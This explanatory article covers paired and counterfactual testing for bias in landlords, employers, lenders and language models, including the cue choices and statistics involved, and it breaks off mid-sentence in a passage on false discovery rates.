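# Adversarial testing methods for detecting bias in human and AI decisions

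## What it means to test a decision for bias

An adversarial bias test is an experiment on a decision-maker. The tester builds a case, or a pair of cases, so that a particular bias would show in the outcome, then records what the decision-maker does. The decision-maker may be an employer reading applications, a landlord answering enquiries, a fingerprint examiner comparing prints or an AI model scoring job candidates. Governments have measured housing discrimination this way since the 1970s, and researchers now run similar tests on language models, the AI systems that read and write text.

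The basic form is the paired test, which puts two cases, alike in every relevant respect but one, to the same decision-maker. Suppose a tester writes to 100 letting agents, each time on behalf of two fictitious applicants for the same flat. A and B have equal incomes, equivalent jobs and equally good references. Their names differ: A's suggests the ethnic majority and B's a minority. A coin toss settles who writes first. An agent accepts an applicant by offering a viewing, and rejects one by refusing or by not replying. The 100 pairs come out like this:

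| | B accepted | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepted** | 40 | 10 |
| **A rejected** | 5 | 45 |

In 85 pairs the agent treated the two applicants alike. The other 15 are discordant pairs, in which only one applicant got a viewing, and any evidence of a preference has to come from them. That applicant was A in 10 pairs and B in 5. The net gap subtracts the second count from the first and divides by all 100 pairs, giving (10 − 5) / 100, or 5 percentage points in A's favour. It equals the difference between the two acceptance rates, since agents accepted A in 50 pairs and B in 45. The flip rate adds the two counts instead, giving (10 + 5) / 100, or 15 per cent. It measures how often the outcome differed between the two applicants, whichever one gained.

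The two numbers can move independently. Had agents favoured A alone in 25 pairs and B alone in 20, the net gap would still be 5 points, but the flip rate would be 45 per cent. With 15 pairs on each side, the flip rate would be 30 per cent and the net gap zero. Real results can be nearly as lopsided. Ross (2002), in *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey*, gives figures from the 1989 national study of American housing, in which Black and white testers asked about the same advertised rental unit. Agents told only the white tester that the unit was available in 17.2 per cent of tests, yet the net gap was 5.5 points. By subtraction, only the Black tester heard that it was available in about 11.7 per cent, which puts the flip rate near 29 per cent. (The housing literature calls the 17.2 per cent the "gross" measure. Some economists use "gross" for the sum of both kinds of discordant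 pair, so the word needs checking wherever it appears.)

Much of that 29 per cent may have nothing to do with race. An agent may let the unit between the two visits, or the second tester may meet a different member of staff. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study*, the economist Joseph Altonji made the formal argument that such accidents produce discordant pairs even if no agent discriminates. Researchers who use the net gap assume that these accidents hurt both testers equally often and therefore cancel out.

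That assumption can fail. Ross gives the example of an agent who does not show a white tester a unit in a minority neighbourhood because the tester is white. The net gap subtracts this case as if it were an accident, and so understates how often race changed the outcome. If agents steer each group away from the other's neighbourhoods, the net gap may be zero despite a good deal of discrimination in both directions.

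The net gap is still the number to start from when testing whether decisions lean one way. Auditors of AI models also distinguish it from the flip rate. *Instability Floors* (2026), on AI agents in clinical settings, states, "A flip rate is not a disparity estimate." Some decisions change when the identical case is run again, and a flip rate includes them. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that rank emergency patients by urgency, therefore reports direction separately, as the number of flips that under-rate the woman's urgency divided by the number that under-rate the man's. The letting agents' equivalent is 10 to 5, a ratio of 2. Tossing a fair coin 15 times produces a split like that fairly often, so the tester needs a significance test before calling it a bias.

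### Bias, noise and the two legal terms

Bias, in the sense used here, is a systematic shift in decisions caused by a factor that should not matter to them. Noise is variation in decisions on the same case that has no consistent direction. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, defined them through the errors that judges of a case make: bias is the average error and noise the variability of the errors. The two add up in a simple way:

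mean squared error = bias² + noise²

A court is biased if its judges all give burglars sentences that are a year too long, and noisy if its judges would give the same burglar anything from a month to seven years. The same court can easily have both problems.

Bias in Kahneman's sense is a distance from the right answer, which a tester seldom knows. A paired test doesn't need that answer, because it compares two decisions with each other. But in the letting example, the 5-point difference could mean that agents turn B away too often or that they let A in too easily, and the table can't distinguish the two.

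The definition of bias also does not settle whether a shift is unfair. A fingerprint examiner who leans towards a match after hearing that the suspect has confessed is biased, though no group is involved. American law has two terms for unfairness between groups. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a rule or practice leaves one group worse off, even if no one was treated differently because of their group. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) illustrates disparate impact with an employer who refuses every applicant with an arrest record. If that excludes proportionately more Black applicants and does little for the business, it can be unlawful even if no individual decision was based on race. The doctrine goes back to the US Supreme Court's 1971 decision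 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which addressed practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

A paired test detects disparate treatment. If an employer rejects everyone with an arrest record, it will reject both a Black applicant and a white applicant who have one. Because the outcomes match, the test does not detect the rule.

The legal status of disparate impact in the United States is unsettled. On 28 October 2026 the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, rescinded its guidance on arrest and conviction records. A Justice Department opinion, described in HR Law Watch's *disparate impact theory faces further federal scrutiny* (2026), holds that liability for disparate impact alone is unconstitutional. In *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?*, the law firm Jenner & Block points out that the employment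 statute, Title VII, provides its own basis for such liability, as do state and local laws. The outcome of this dispute may affect how measurements of impact can be used in law, but it does not affect the measurements themselves.

### Why records of real decisions rarely settle the matter

Studying how agents treated real applicants would be cheaper than sending fictitious ones, but records of real decisions can't show on their own whether the agents were biased. Suppose an agency's files show that it accepted half of its majority applicants and two-fifths of its minority applicants. To call the difference bias, an analyst has to know what would have happened to the minority applicants had they belonged to the majority and been the same in every other way. The National Research Council treats this as a problem of missing data, because each real applicant has only one of the two outcomes.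 Collecting more files doesn't supply the other one.

Analysts instead adjust for the differences they can see, such as income or education, but they cannot adjust for differences missing from their data. For example, an agent may have noticed a hesitant reference that never reached the file. Rao and Reeves point out that the ideal comparison in hiring is between people who would be equally productive if hired, but nobody observes the productivity of rejected applicants. Ross adds that a home buyer's initial request strongly influences the treatment that follows, and market data typically omit that request.

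Pooled records can overstate or understate bias. If minority applicants deal, on average, with firms that have stricter standards, the records may show a gap even though every firm treats its own applicants alike. People may also avoid lenders they expect to refuse them and pay more to borrow elsewhere. Those refusals are never recorded, so approval rates make the market look fairer than it is.

An experiment gets round this by setting the factor on purpose. If a coin toss decides which name goes on which application, the name cannot be connected, except by luck, with the quality of the references or with anything else in the file, recorded or not. The difference in average outcomes then estimates the average effect of the name:

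average effect = E(Y | X = A) − E(Y | X = B)

Here Y is the outcome, X is the name the tester assigned, and E is the average over cases. The subtraction gives the effect of the name because the tester chose X, whereas the same subtraction on records of past decisions gives only an association.

Testers cannot assign a person's race, so they vary a cue to it, such as a name or photograph, and measure the response to that cue. When human testers visit a letting office, the comparison is also approximate in other respects, because two people never behave identically. Written applications can be matched more closely. AI models allow the closest comparison, because a tester can run a model on one version of a file and then on the other, with no memory of the first run. This gives both outcomes for the same case, which the National Research Council thought nearly impossible to obtain for a real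 person. Random variation between runs still remains.

### Four designs

This kind of testing developed in housing. Local fair housing groups sent out the first pairs of testers after the Fair Housing Act of 1968, often to enforce it, though the National Research Council says small samples and unstandardised procedures weakened their early work. HUD, the US housing department, then ran national studies, released in 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012. In the early 2000s, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan adapted the method to résumés, randomly assigning them racially distinctive names, which removed the differences between live testers. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) ran the same experiment on language models in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, altering applications for teaching jobs and comparing the models' ratings.

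Paired tests are still the standard way to test whether a particular factor changes how human decision-makers treat applicants or customers. A paired test that uses written applications from fictitious people is called a correspondence study. Two identical applications may make the recipient suspicious, so testers usually vary the wording and layout slightly while keeping the two applicants equally strong.

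Repeating cases is a good way to test experts who judge evidence. The tester gives examiners a case they have already decided, without telling them they have seen it before. If nothing about the case has changed, a different answer is noise. UNSW's *Daniel Kahneman on 'noise'* (2021) mentions fingerprint analysts who judged the same print differently at different times. If the tester has added an irrelevant detail, such as a confession, and the answers shift towards it more than they shift on an unchanged case, the detail has biased the examiners. Kahneman's noise audit is a related design that gives one case to many people who do the same job. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent on the same risk, but the actual difference was about 55 per cent.

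A counterfactual probe is an input to an AI model that the tester reruns with one attribute changed and everything else held fixed. It applies the paired test to a model and takes little enough effort to repeat thousands of times. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026), for instance, varied the gender of a statement's attributed speaker and counted how often a model's answer changed on whether the statement was false. Testers can count changes from true to false separately from changes from false to true.

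In red-teaming, people or programs search freely for inputs that produce a bad decision, without a fixed comparison. This suits testers who do not yet know which factor to worry about. Red-teaming can prove that a failure exists but cannot estimate how common it is, because the searcher keeps only the inputs that caused failures. A sensible approach is to use red-teaming to identify a possible factor, then measure its effect with probes on fresh cases.

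### What a tester decides first

Before building any cases the tester has to fix the decision, the factor and the reach of the claim.

The reported rate of discrimination can depend on which decision is tested. For the 1989 housing study, Ross's figure of 17.2 per cent concerns only whether rental agents said the advertised unit was available. The National Research council, drawing on the same study, reports discriminatory treatment in over 50 per cent of encounters. An encounter includes many other occasions for unequal treatment, such as whether the agent mentions other units, invites the tester to inspect or makes a follow-up call. Measuring more outcomes also creates more chances for accidental differences. A tester who picks the outcome after seeing the results can therefore report very different rates, so the plan should specify the outcome before testing begins.

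The factor must be defined just as precisely. "Ethnicity" is too broad to test, but a tester can vary a particular set of names on otherwise equivalent applications. The plan must also state what the factor is being compared with, because an effect is always relative to an alternative.

Claims of bias also differ in scope, and may concern one decision, one decision-maker or a whole market. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of biases that models do not mention, gives a good example of a single decision. The model Gemini 2.5 Flash twice judged a university application with perfect grades and an SAT score of 1130, with only the pronouns changed. It rejected the male version, calling the score a "significant hurdle", and reached a different decision on the female one. One such pair could be noise. Kahneman holds that bias, unlike noise, can be recognised in a single decision, but his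 example is a woman who is not hired because she is a woman, and an outside tester does not know the reason for the decision. Over the whole set of applications the female versions came out ahead by about 4 points, which is good evidence that the model favours female applicants but does not prove that the pronoun decided this particular case. For a single human decision, the tester needs evidence beyond the pair, such as an email or a stated reason that does not fit the file.

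To judge whether a particular decision-maker is biased, a tester must give it many pairs, which most market studies do not do. Suppose each of the 100 letting agents received one pair. The table above could come from five agents who always turn B away and 95 who are merely erratic, or from 100 agents who all lean slightly towards A. The tester could not tell which was true or, in the first case, identify the five. The National Research Council notes that this creates a difficulty for enforcement officials and mentions one remedy, further tests of the firms flagged in the first round. Repeating tests is easy with an AI model, but the tester has to specify what counts as the decision-maker. *Instability Floors* recommends auditing a model in the deployed system's configuration, since the same model may decide differently under other settings.

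One pair per firm is enough to test a market, but the results depend on how the tester chose the firms. The 1989 study drew advertisements at random from Sunday newspapers in 25 metropolitan areas and weighted the results to represent advertised housing nationally. Its estimates apply to qualified people who walk in and ask about a unit in the paper. They don't cover homes that were never advertised there or buyers who find an agent through friends. Ross also cautions that such a study measures how often testers meet adverse treatment, which differs from the harm real home seekers suffer, because real people learn whom to avoid. Audits of AI models have a similar limit. *EQUITRIAGE* describes how models behave on its test cases, and projecting those results to an actual emergency department would require reweighting them by how often each kind of patient arrives.

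## Choosing the signal and building matched cases

After choosing which decision to test and which factor to vary, a tester has to write the cases, and any mistake at this stage recurs in every pair. If the minority applicant's letter is also slightly blunter than the other letter, a thousand pairs will give a very precise estimate of the combined effect of minority status and bluntness, rather than the effect of minority status alone.

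### From a base case to a pair

The base case should be one the decision-maker might really receive. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) drew its base cases from an existing collection of first-person questions to AI models. The researchers picked 501 that asked whether to seek medical care, what salary to request or whether some treatment was illegal, then recombined the parts. For example, they joined 185 descriptions of symptoms to 24 ways of asking for advice, which gave 4,440 medical questions. The base case should also leave the decision open, because an applicant whom every agent accepts produces no discordant pairs, even if some agents are biased against the name.

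Next the tester picks a cue and writes the second version by changing only that cue. Both versions should state the facts that bear on the decision, because a decision-maker may guess a missing fact from the cue. For example, a landlord who sees no income on the form may infer a low one from the name. A program that lists every difference between the two versions will catch mistakes that a reader misses. Tonneau and colleagues ran such a comparison on 14,440 pairs that differed in dialect and found that every number was unchanged but some place names had become colloquial.

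Someone then needs to read the changed version on its own to check that it is still believable. For example, changing "he" to "she" in a CV can produce a woman who belonged to a fraternity, and the replies may reflect confusion more than bias. The best reader is someone who knows the setting, belongs to the group in question and doesn't know what the test is for.

Testers have to exclude comparisons in which the attribute affects the right answer. A doctor may properly treat a woman's abdominal pain differently from a man's because she could be pregnant, and the answer to a question about racial discrimination at work can depend on the asker's race. Tonneau and colleagues kept only questions whose right answer did not depend on race or gender, so they could justifiably treat a difference as bias. A tester who wants to use the excluded cases should list them before seeing any results and analyse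 them separately.

### What a name carries

Real applications have names on them, so a name is a natural cue, but it fails if readers don't connect it with the group. In 2015 a study led by Rajeev Darolia of the University of Missouri found no racial discrimination among employers, and the press reported it as a sign of progress. Its Black applicants had the first names Chloe and Ryan, and only the surnames Washington and Jefferson hinted at race. Most Americans with those surnames are Black, but an employer may not know that. The result could mean that the employers were fair or that they didn't notice the cue. Gaddis, in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked people directly which race they associated with a series of names.

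Names that do signal race tend to signal class as well. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected 151,899 judgements of 1,000 full names from 11,530 people in the United States. On average, people guessed that holders of Black and Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than holders of white names. One survey supplied the education outright. Told that both people had a high school diploma or a state university degree, respondents still put those with Black names in a lower class. An Ivy League degree narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it. Giving two applicants the same degree therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will see them as socially equal. (The survey did ask people to think about class, which an employer skimming CVs may never do.)

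Names chosen to signal race can also signal foreignness. *Validated Names Selection*, an online tool for choosing names, draws on surveys in which 4,026 people in the United States rated 600 names for race, citizenship, income and education. They thought people with Hispanic names were about 20 percentage points less likely to be US citizens than people with white names. White names can also suggest foreignness. One of the lists that Tonneau and colleagues used includes Avrohom, Kacper and Vasilios as names for white men and Mamadou as a name for Black men, so it varies religion and national origin along with race.

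Whether a name's class signal is a problem depends on what the tester wants to measure. If employers reject Jamal partly because they assume he is poor, real applicants named Jamal are harmed by that too, so a tester measuring how employers treat them should leave the signal in. A tester who wants the effect of race with class held constant has to remove it, though some scholars doubt that race can ever vary on its own. Crabtree and colleagues accept both aims, as long as the researcher states which one applies. They also suggest crossing the two factors, so that each name appears with high-status details in some cases and low-status details in others.

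Validated name databases help with either aim. Their makers select names from population records, then ask people what each name suggests, since the public's impressions can differ from the records. For three of their surveys, Crabtree and colleagues chose first names for which at least 90 per cent of holders belonged to a single group (white, Asian or Hispanic). They used a threshold of 80 per cent for Black names because fewer are so distinctive. In *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, Elder and Hayes (2023) published ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames. They also published ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics, which varied widely even among names of the same race and gender.

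To use such a database, a tester discards names that raters often assign to the wrong group, then looks for a set of names from each group with similar ratings for income, education and anything else that might sway the decision. But Crabtree and colleagues found that the class ratings of most Black names did not overlap with those of most white names. Names that match on class are therefore unusual for at least one group, and the result may not hold for more common names.

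However good the ratings, one name per group is not enough, because a reader may react to something peculiar to that name. Suppose that each name shifts the acceptance rate by its own random amount, on top of any effect of the group, and that these shifts have a standard deviation of σ. With k names per group, the choice of names adds an error to the measured gap with a standard deviation of

σ × √(2 / k)

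If σ is 3 percentage points, using one name per group gives an error of about 4.2 points, nearly as large as the 5-point gap among the letting agents. Using twenty names per group reduces this error to just under 1 point, while sending more letters under the same two names does not reduce it. But extra names cannot remove a class signal that all of one group's names share, so the tester also needs the ratings.

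### Stating the group outright

An explicit statement of race avoids the guesswork, and it adds only a word or two. The trouble is that writers rarely mention some groups. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, studied templates, which are sentences with a slot for the group. One set consists of job definitions, such as what a cartoonist does, with a slot for a racial adjective before the job title. The researchers filled the slots with six groups and had language models classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. For each group they computed

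gap = (share of the group's positive or neutral sentences classed as negative) − (average of that share over all groups)

On one of the three sets of templates, most of the ten models trained for the task classed harmless sentences about white people as negative significantly more often than average. All ten were also less likely than average to err in the positive direction on those sentences. The same pattern was weaker on the other two sets and in models given the task as a plain instruction. Sentences about African Americans often showed similar gaps.

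Kohankhaki and colleagues attribute the distortion to markedness, the habit of naming a group only when it departs from the assumed default, rather than to hostility toward white people. American texts say "CEO" for a white man and add an adjective for other people, so "a White CEO" is an unusual phrase, and models may be reacting to that. This explanation is a conjecture, and testing it properly would require training a model from scratch on text that labels every group equally often. The distortion itself appeared across many models and templates.

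An unusual label can hide a bias as easily as it can create the appearance of one. Suppose a model classifies 10 per cent of unlabelled sentences as negative, 16 per cent of those labelled Black and 15 per cent of those labelled white. The 1-point difference between the labelled versions looks like near-equal treatment. But if the rise from 10 to 15 per cent comes from the oddness of the word "white", the comparison may have hidden most of a bias against Black people. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest adding the unlabelled version to the test, so that "a CEO" is compared with "a White CEO". That would show the effect of the label, but the unlabelled version isn't a clean baseline, because a model may treat "a CEO" as a mixture of groups.

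### Dialect and conversation history

Dialect can signal a group that the text never mentions. In the matched guise technique, which comes from sociolinguistics, people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the technique to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave twelve models, the newest of them GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standard American English, and compared what the models predicted about the writers. One text begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the matching text has "I am" instead of "I be".

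In invented trials where such a text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of the defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of the others. When the defendants were already guilty of murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of those who used African American English and 22.8 per cent of the others. When the researchers asked GPT-4 explicitly about African Americans, its strongest associations were all positive.

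A dialect pair changes grammar, spelling and formality at once, so the models may have been marking down informal writing. Hofmann and colleagues repeated the test with Appalachian English and with garbled text, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could explain the results. They also ran it with translations of the same tweets, to isolate the language, and with unrelated tweets from each dialect, which are more realistic because dialect and subject matter go together in real life. The two sets of tweets gave largely similar results.

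Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in later models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, three models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets on twelve traits. The standard English versions still scored better on nearly every trait. The gaps were mostly small to moderate when the model saw one tweet at a time, and larger when it saw both. Telling the model which dialect it was reading often widened the gap, which Kondapally and colleagues present as contrary to the earlier finding. But Hofmann's explicit test asked about African Americans as a group, whereas the later test named the dialect of a tweet already written in that dialect.

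Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended the method to housing judgements and added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They found bias related to both racial identity and the prestige of the language variety. A pair that compares African American English with standard English varies both, so it can't separate their effects.

A conversation history is the least obvious cue. Tonneau and colleagues took earlier chats between AI models and Americans whose race and gender were on record, and placed one before each question. This resembles how people use chatbots, but it adds much more information than the user's race and gender. The average question grew from 42 words to 182 or 288, depending on the source of the chats, and in one of the two sources, the chats for different groups were not on the same topic.

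### One group, several answers

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether the choice of cue matters by putting all four kinds of cue into the same questions. They used three lists of first names, African American English, two collections of chats, and notes stating the user's race or gender. The combinations produced 14.8 million prompts for three models, the small open models LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The models could answer only yes or no, or with a salary figure.

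For each question, the researchers subtracted the average answer without a cue from the average answer with it. This gives a list of shifts for each cue. If two cues for the same race convey the same thing, the correlation between their lists should be near 1.

| Cues compared, same race | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Chats from different collections | 0.92 |
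| Names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Chats and other types of cue | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other types of cue | 0.49 |

The agreement between name lists offers limited reassurance, because most of it must come from the effect of adding any name at all. Black names and white names also shifted the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. Across all the cues, the shifts from Black and white versions of the same cue correlated at 0.98, while those from different types of cue for the same race correlated at only 0.66.

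The measured bias also varied with the cue. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, the rate of "yes" answers for Black users divided by the rate for white users ranged from 0.959 to 1.024, so an auditor could have reported that the model favoured either group, depending on the cue used. At least two cues pointed in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap, in eight of the nine combinations of model and task for race and in eight for gender. A test with a single cue would have given a different direction of bias from most cues 32.4 per cent of the time for race and 22.6 per cent for gender.

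Those last figures need care because the majority direction may be wrong, and three of the roughly eight votes on race come from the name lists, which behave almost identically. Many of the gaps are also tiny. LLaMA's salary advice counts as a reversal although its ratios ranged only from 0.994 to 1.015. The safer conclusion is that a gap of a few per cent, measured with one cue, is weak evidence of how a model treats the group in general.

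A rough formula shows how the direction can change while the model's response to race stays the same:

measured gap = r × b + c

Here r is the share of cases in which the decision-maker picks up the group from the cue, b is the effect of picking it up, and c is the effect of everything else the cue changes. Suppose b is −4 points. If the cue is an explicit statement that the decision-maker always picks up and that changes nothing else, the gap is −4 points. If the cue is a dialect from which the decision-maker picks up the group one time in ten, and its phrasing also raises the rate of favourable answers by 2 points, the gap is −0.4 + 2, or +1.6 points.

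Both r and c do vary. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to infer the user's race from the prompts with Black cues, and this is how often they answered "Black":

| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-5.2 | OLMo-2 | What else the cue changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% | mentions what often goes unsaid |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | 0% | class, religion, national origin |
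| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% | grammar, formality |
| Conversation history | 0.1–1.7% | 0.2% | 0% | length, topic, tone |

OLMo-2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers by up to 8 per cent, more than in either of the other models. The wording alone may have caused this. A model's answer about a user's race is only a rough guide to what influences its other answers, but testers can at least ask the question to find out when the model isn't picking up a cue.

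Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that real users give off, and reporting the result for each and the range across them instead of one pooled figure. By that standard, names are the first choice for testing a CV screener, but dialect and history deserve at least as much attention when testing a chatbot.

### A bad edit and its repair

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an AI model that scores rental enquiries for an American landlord treats Black and white men differently. The base case reads:

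> My name is Todd Williams. I work full time as a dental technician and earn $58,000 a year. I have rented my present apartment for four years and can send a reference. May I view the two-bedroom apartment on Saturday?

A careless edit might produce this:

> My name is Jamal Washington and I am a Black man. I work as a technician and make $58,000. I been renting my place four years and my landlord can vouch for me. Can I come see the apartment Saturday?

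If the model scores this letter lower, nobody can tell why, because the edit uses a first name, a surname, an explicit statement and a dialect together. Few people would tell a landlord their race, and Todd's letter doesn't mention his. The edit also drops "full time" and "dental" from the job description and replaces the offer to send a reference with an assurance that one exists. The model could reasonably score the letter lower for those changes.

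The repair changes one word:

> My name is Darnell Williams. I work full time as a dental technician and earn $58,000 a year. I have rented my current apartment for four years and can send a reference. May I view the two-bedroom apartment on Saturday?

Williams is a common surname among both Black and white Americans, so only the first name signals race. The tester should use about twenty first names for each race, including Todd and Darnell, and choose them from a database of name ratings so that raters recognise the race and rate the two sets similarly for income and education. To test dialect as well, the tester keeps the name the same, translates the letter into the other dialect without changing the full-time job, the salary or the offer of a reference, and reports that result separately. For a human landlord, the tester would also reword one letter and assign the two names to the two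 letters at random.

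## Paired tests of employers, landlords and lenders

A tester can present a matched pair to a human decision-maker by sending two people or two written applications. Economists call the method an audit study when it uses live applicants. Live applicants can follow an enquiry through a viewing or an interview and notice things that never appear in a letter. Written applications are cheaper, so one study can send tens of thousands of them.

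### Sending two people

The organiser recruits testers in pairs, one from each group, and matches them on whatever the decision-maker will see or hear, such as sex, age, dress and manner. Each pair then learns a common story. For a rental test, the story covers income, job, household, credit and the kind of home wanted, and makes both testers comfortably eligible. They rehearse until they volunteer the same facts, ask the same questions and handle awkward questions the same way.

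Training can also bias a test. In employment audits run by the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, trainers told the testers about "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States". The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman objected that testers who had heard this might unconsciously behave in ways that produced the expected result. Neumark treats this as one reason researchers moved to written applications in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*. Organisers who still need live testers can at least limit the training to what testers should do and record.

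The two testers visit separately. The second visit should come soon enough that the home is probably still available, but not so soon that the agent connects the two visits. A coin toss determines who goes first. Each tester fills in a standard form straight afterwards, before speaking to the other. The form should cover mostly facts: which homes the agent mentioned and showed, the rent and deposit quoted, any questions about income, and whether anyone rang back. A coordinator who took no part in the visits compares the forms.

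HUD's 2012 national study shows what this detail is worth. It comprised more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Agents were about as willing to give minority testers an appointment as white testers, and nearly always told both about at least one home. The differences came later, in how many homes each tester heard about and saw:

| Compared with equally qualified white testers | Fewer homes mentioned | Fewer homes shown |
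|---|---|---|
| Black renters | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Hispanic renters | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Asian renters | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Black buyers | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Asian buyers | 15.5% | 18.8% |

The study found no statistically significant difference for Hispanic buyers on either measure. A written test that counted only appointment offers would have missed most of the results in this table.

Lenders are harder to test, because making a false statement on a mortgage application is a federal crime in the United States. Testers therefore stop at the enquiry. They can record whether a loan officer replies, which products the officer suggests and how much help the officer offers, but not whether the lender would have approved the loan or at what rate. In *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, Hanson, Hawley and colleagues (2016) emailed loan officers under Black and white names. The net gap in replies was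 1.8 percentage points in favour of the white names. They also randomised the credit scores in the emails, and found that a Black name reduced replies about as much as a credit score 71 points lower. Adding one randomised detail in this way makes the size of a bias easier to understand.

### Sending written applications

In a correspondence study, the tester first defines which vacancies or advertisements count, then draws a sample of them. A program assembles each application from a stock of schools, past jobs and layouts, and assigns the name at random. Every applicant needs a working email address and telephone number that no other applicant to the same firm shares, so that the tester can trace each reply to the right applicant. The tester spaces the applications out, records every reply for a fixed period, and turns down any invitation promptly.

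Correspondence studies of hiring usually measure whether the employer contacted the applicant. They can't measure how the interview would go, whether a job offer would follow or what the job would pay. Two applicants who both receive a reply count as equally treated, even if one reply is much warmer. Testers can code the content of replies, but this takes judgement, and the coder shouldn't know which name received which reply.

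Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment made this the standard design for studying hiring. They sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually four to each job, two with distinctively Black names and two with distinctively white ones. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the white-named applicants and 6.45 per cent of the Black-named ones, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. At those rates, an applicant with a white name could expect one callback for about every ten applications, and an applicant with a Black name one for about every fifteen.

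Four applications per job were too few to judge any single employer.

### The same question, put to 108 firms

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports an experiment designed to compare firms. The researchers started with the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, and found 108 employers that regularly advertised entry-level jobs in many places through a website the researchers could use. They aimed to sample 125 vacancies at each employer, all in different counties, so that a single prejudiced manager could not determine a firm's result.

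The team planned to send each vacancy four pairs of applications, with one Black and one white name in every pair. It sent the pairs a day or two apart to avoid detection. Research assistants submitted most of the first wave by hand, and the team then used its own software. Some vacancies closed early, but 87 per cent received all eight applications. In total, the team sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 jobs between 2019 and 2021, with a break of several months for the pandemic.

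The program drew the other details at random and independently of the name. Applicants were between 22 and 58 years old, had attended a public high school near the job, and had two or three previous jobs with nearby employers. Half had a two-year college degree. If a firm required a personality test, the software filled in passing answers. Kline and colleagues limited the influence of any single name by combining 19 first names for each race and sex with a list of surnames, which gave about 500 full names per group. They detected no difference in contact rates among first names of the same race and sex, which is some evidence that the names' class signals did not drive the result.

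Employers contacted about 24 per cent of applicants within 30 days, nearly three times the rate in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study. Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Employers contacted applicants with white names at a higher rate in 12 of the 13 months of the experiment. Voicemails accounted for most of the gap.

Whether a gap of 2.1 points shows less discrimination than earlier studies found depends on the measure. It is 9 per cent of the contact rate for Black names, whereas a review of earlier American experiments found that white applicants typically received 36 per cent more callbacks than Black applicants. But two other recent studies found nearly the same gaps, 2.4 and 2.6 points, which were 23 and 17 per cent of the Black contact rate because employers in those studies replied to a smaller share of applicants. Testers should report both contact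 rates so that readers can calculate the difference and the ratio.

The gaps also varied widely among firms. The racial gap had a standard deviation across firms of 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero, which alone would have suggested that gender made no difference, but the standard deviation was 2.7 points because some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

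These standard deviations describe the firms' true gaps, after Kline and colleagues removed the part due to chance. The correction matters a great deal here. With 500 applications from each group and a contact rate of 24 per cent, chance alone gives one firm's measured gap a standard error of roughly

√(2 × 0.24 × 0.76 / 500) = 0.027, or 2.7 points

Sampling error would give the measured gaps a standard deviation of about 3.3 points even if the true figure was 1.9, so a ranking of firms by measured gap would partly reflect luck. For the same reason, 1,000 applications are not enough to show that a firm with the average gap of 2.1 points discriminates at all. Comparing applications within the same job reduces this error somewhat.

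Firms that contacted applicants from the same few telephone numbers, a sign of centralised recruiting, had much smaller racial gaps. More profitable firms and federal contractors also had smaller gaps, but to a lesser degree. Gaps were larger in sectors where staff deal with customers. Industry explained about half of the variation between firms, while location explained surprisingly little. These are correlations, so they don't prove that a firm could reduce its gap by centralising recruitment, although that would be sensible to try.

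### What a 5 per cent false discovery rate means

Kline and colleagues then asked which of the 108 firms discriminated against Black applicants, and flagged 23 at a false discovery rate of 5 per cent. This rate is the expected share of mistakes among the flagged firms, so about 22 of the 23 should have been flagged correctly.

This differs from testing each firm at the usual 5 per cent significance level, which limits the chance of flagging a firm that treats everyone alike. If all 108 firms were fair, such a test would still flag five or six of them on average, all by mistake. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged firms that were flagged by mistake, so readers can use it to judge how much of the list to believe.

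The calculation starts from each firm's p-value, the chance that a fair firm would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. A tester who flags every firm with a p-value below some threshold can estimate

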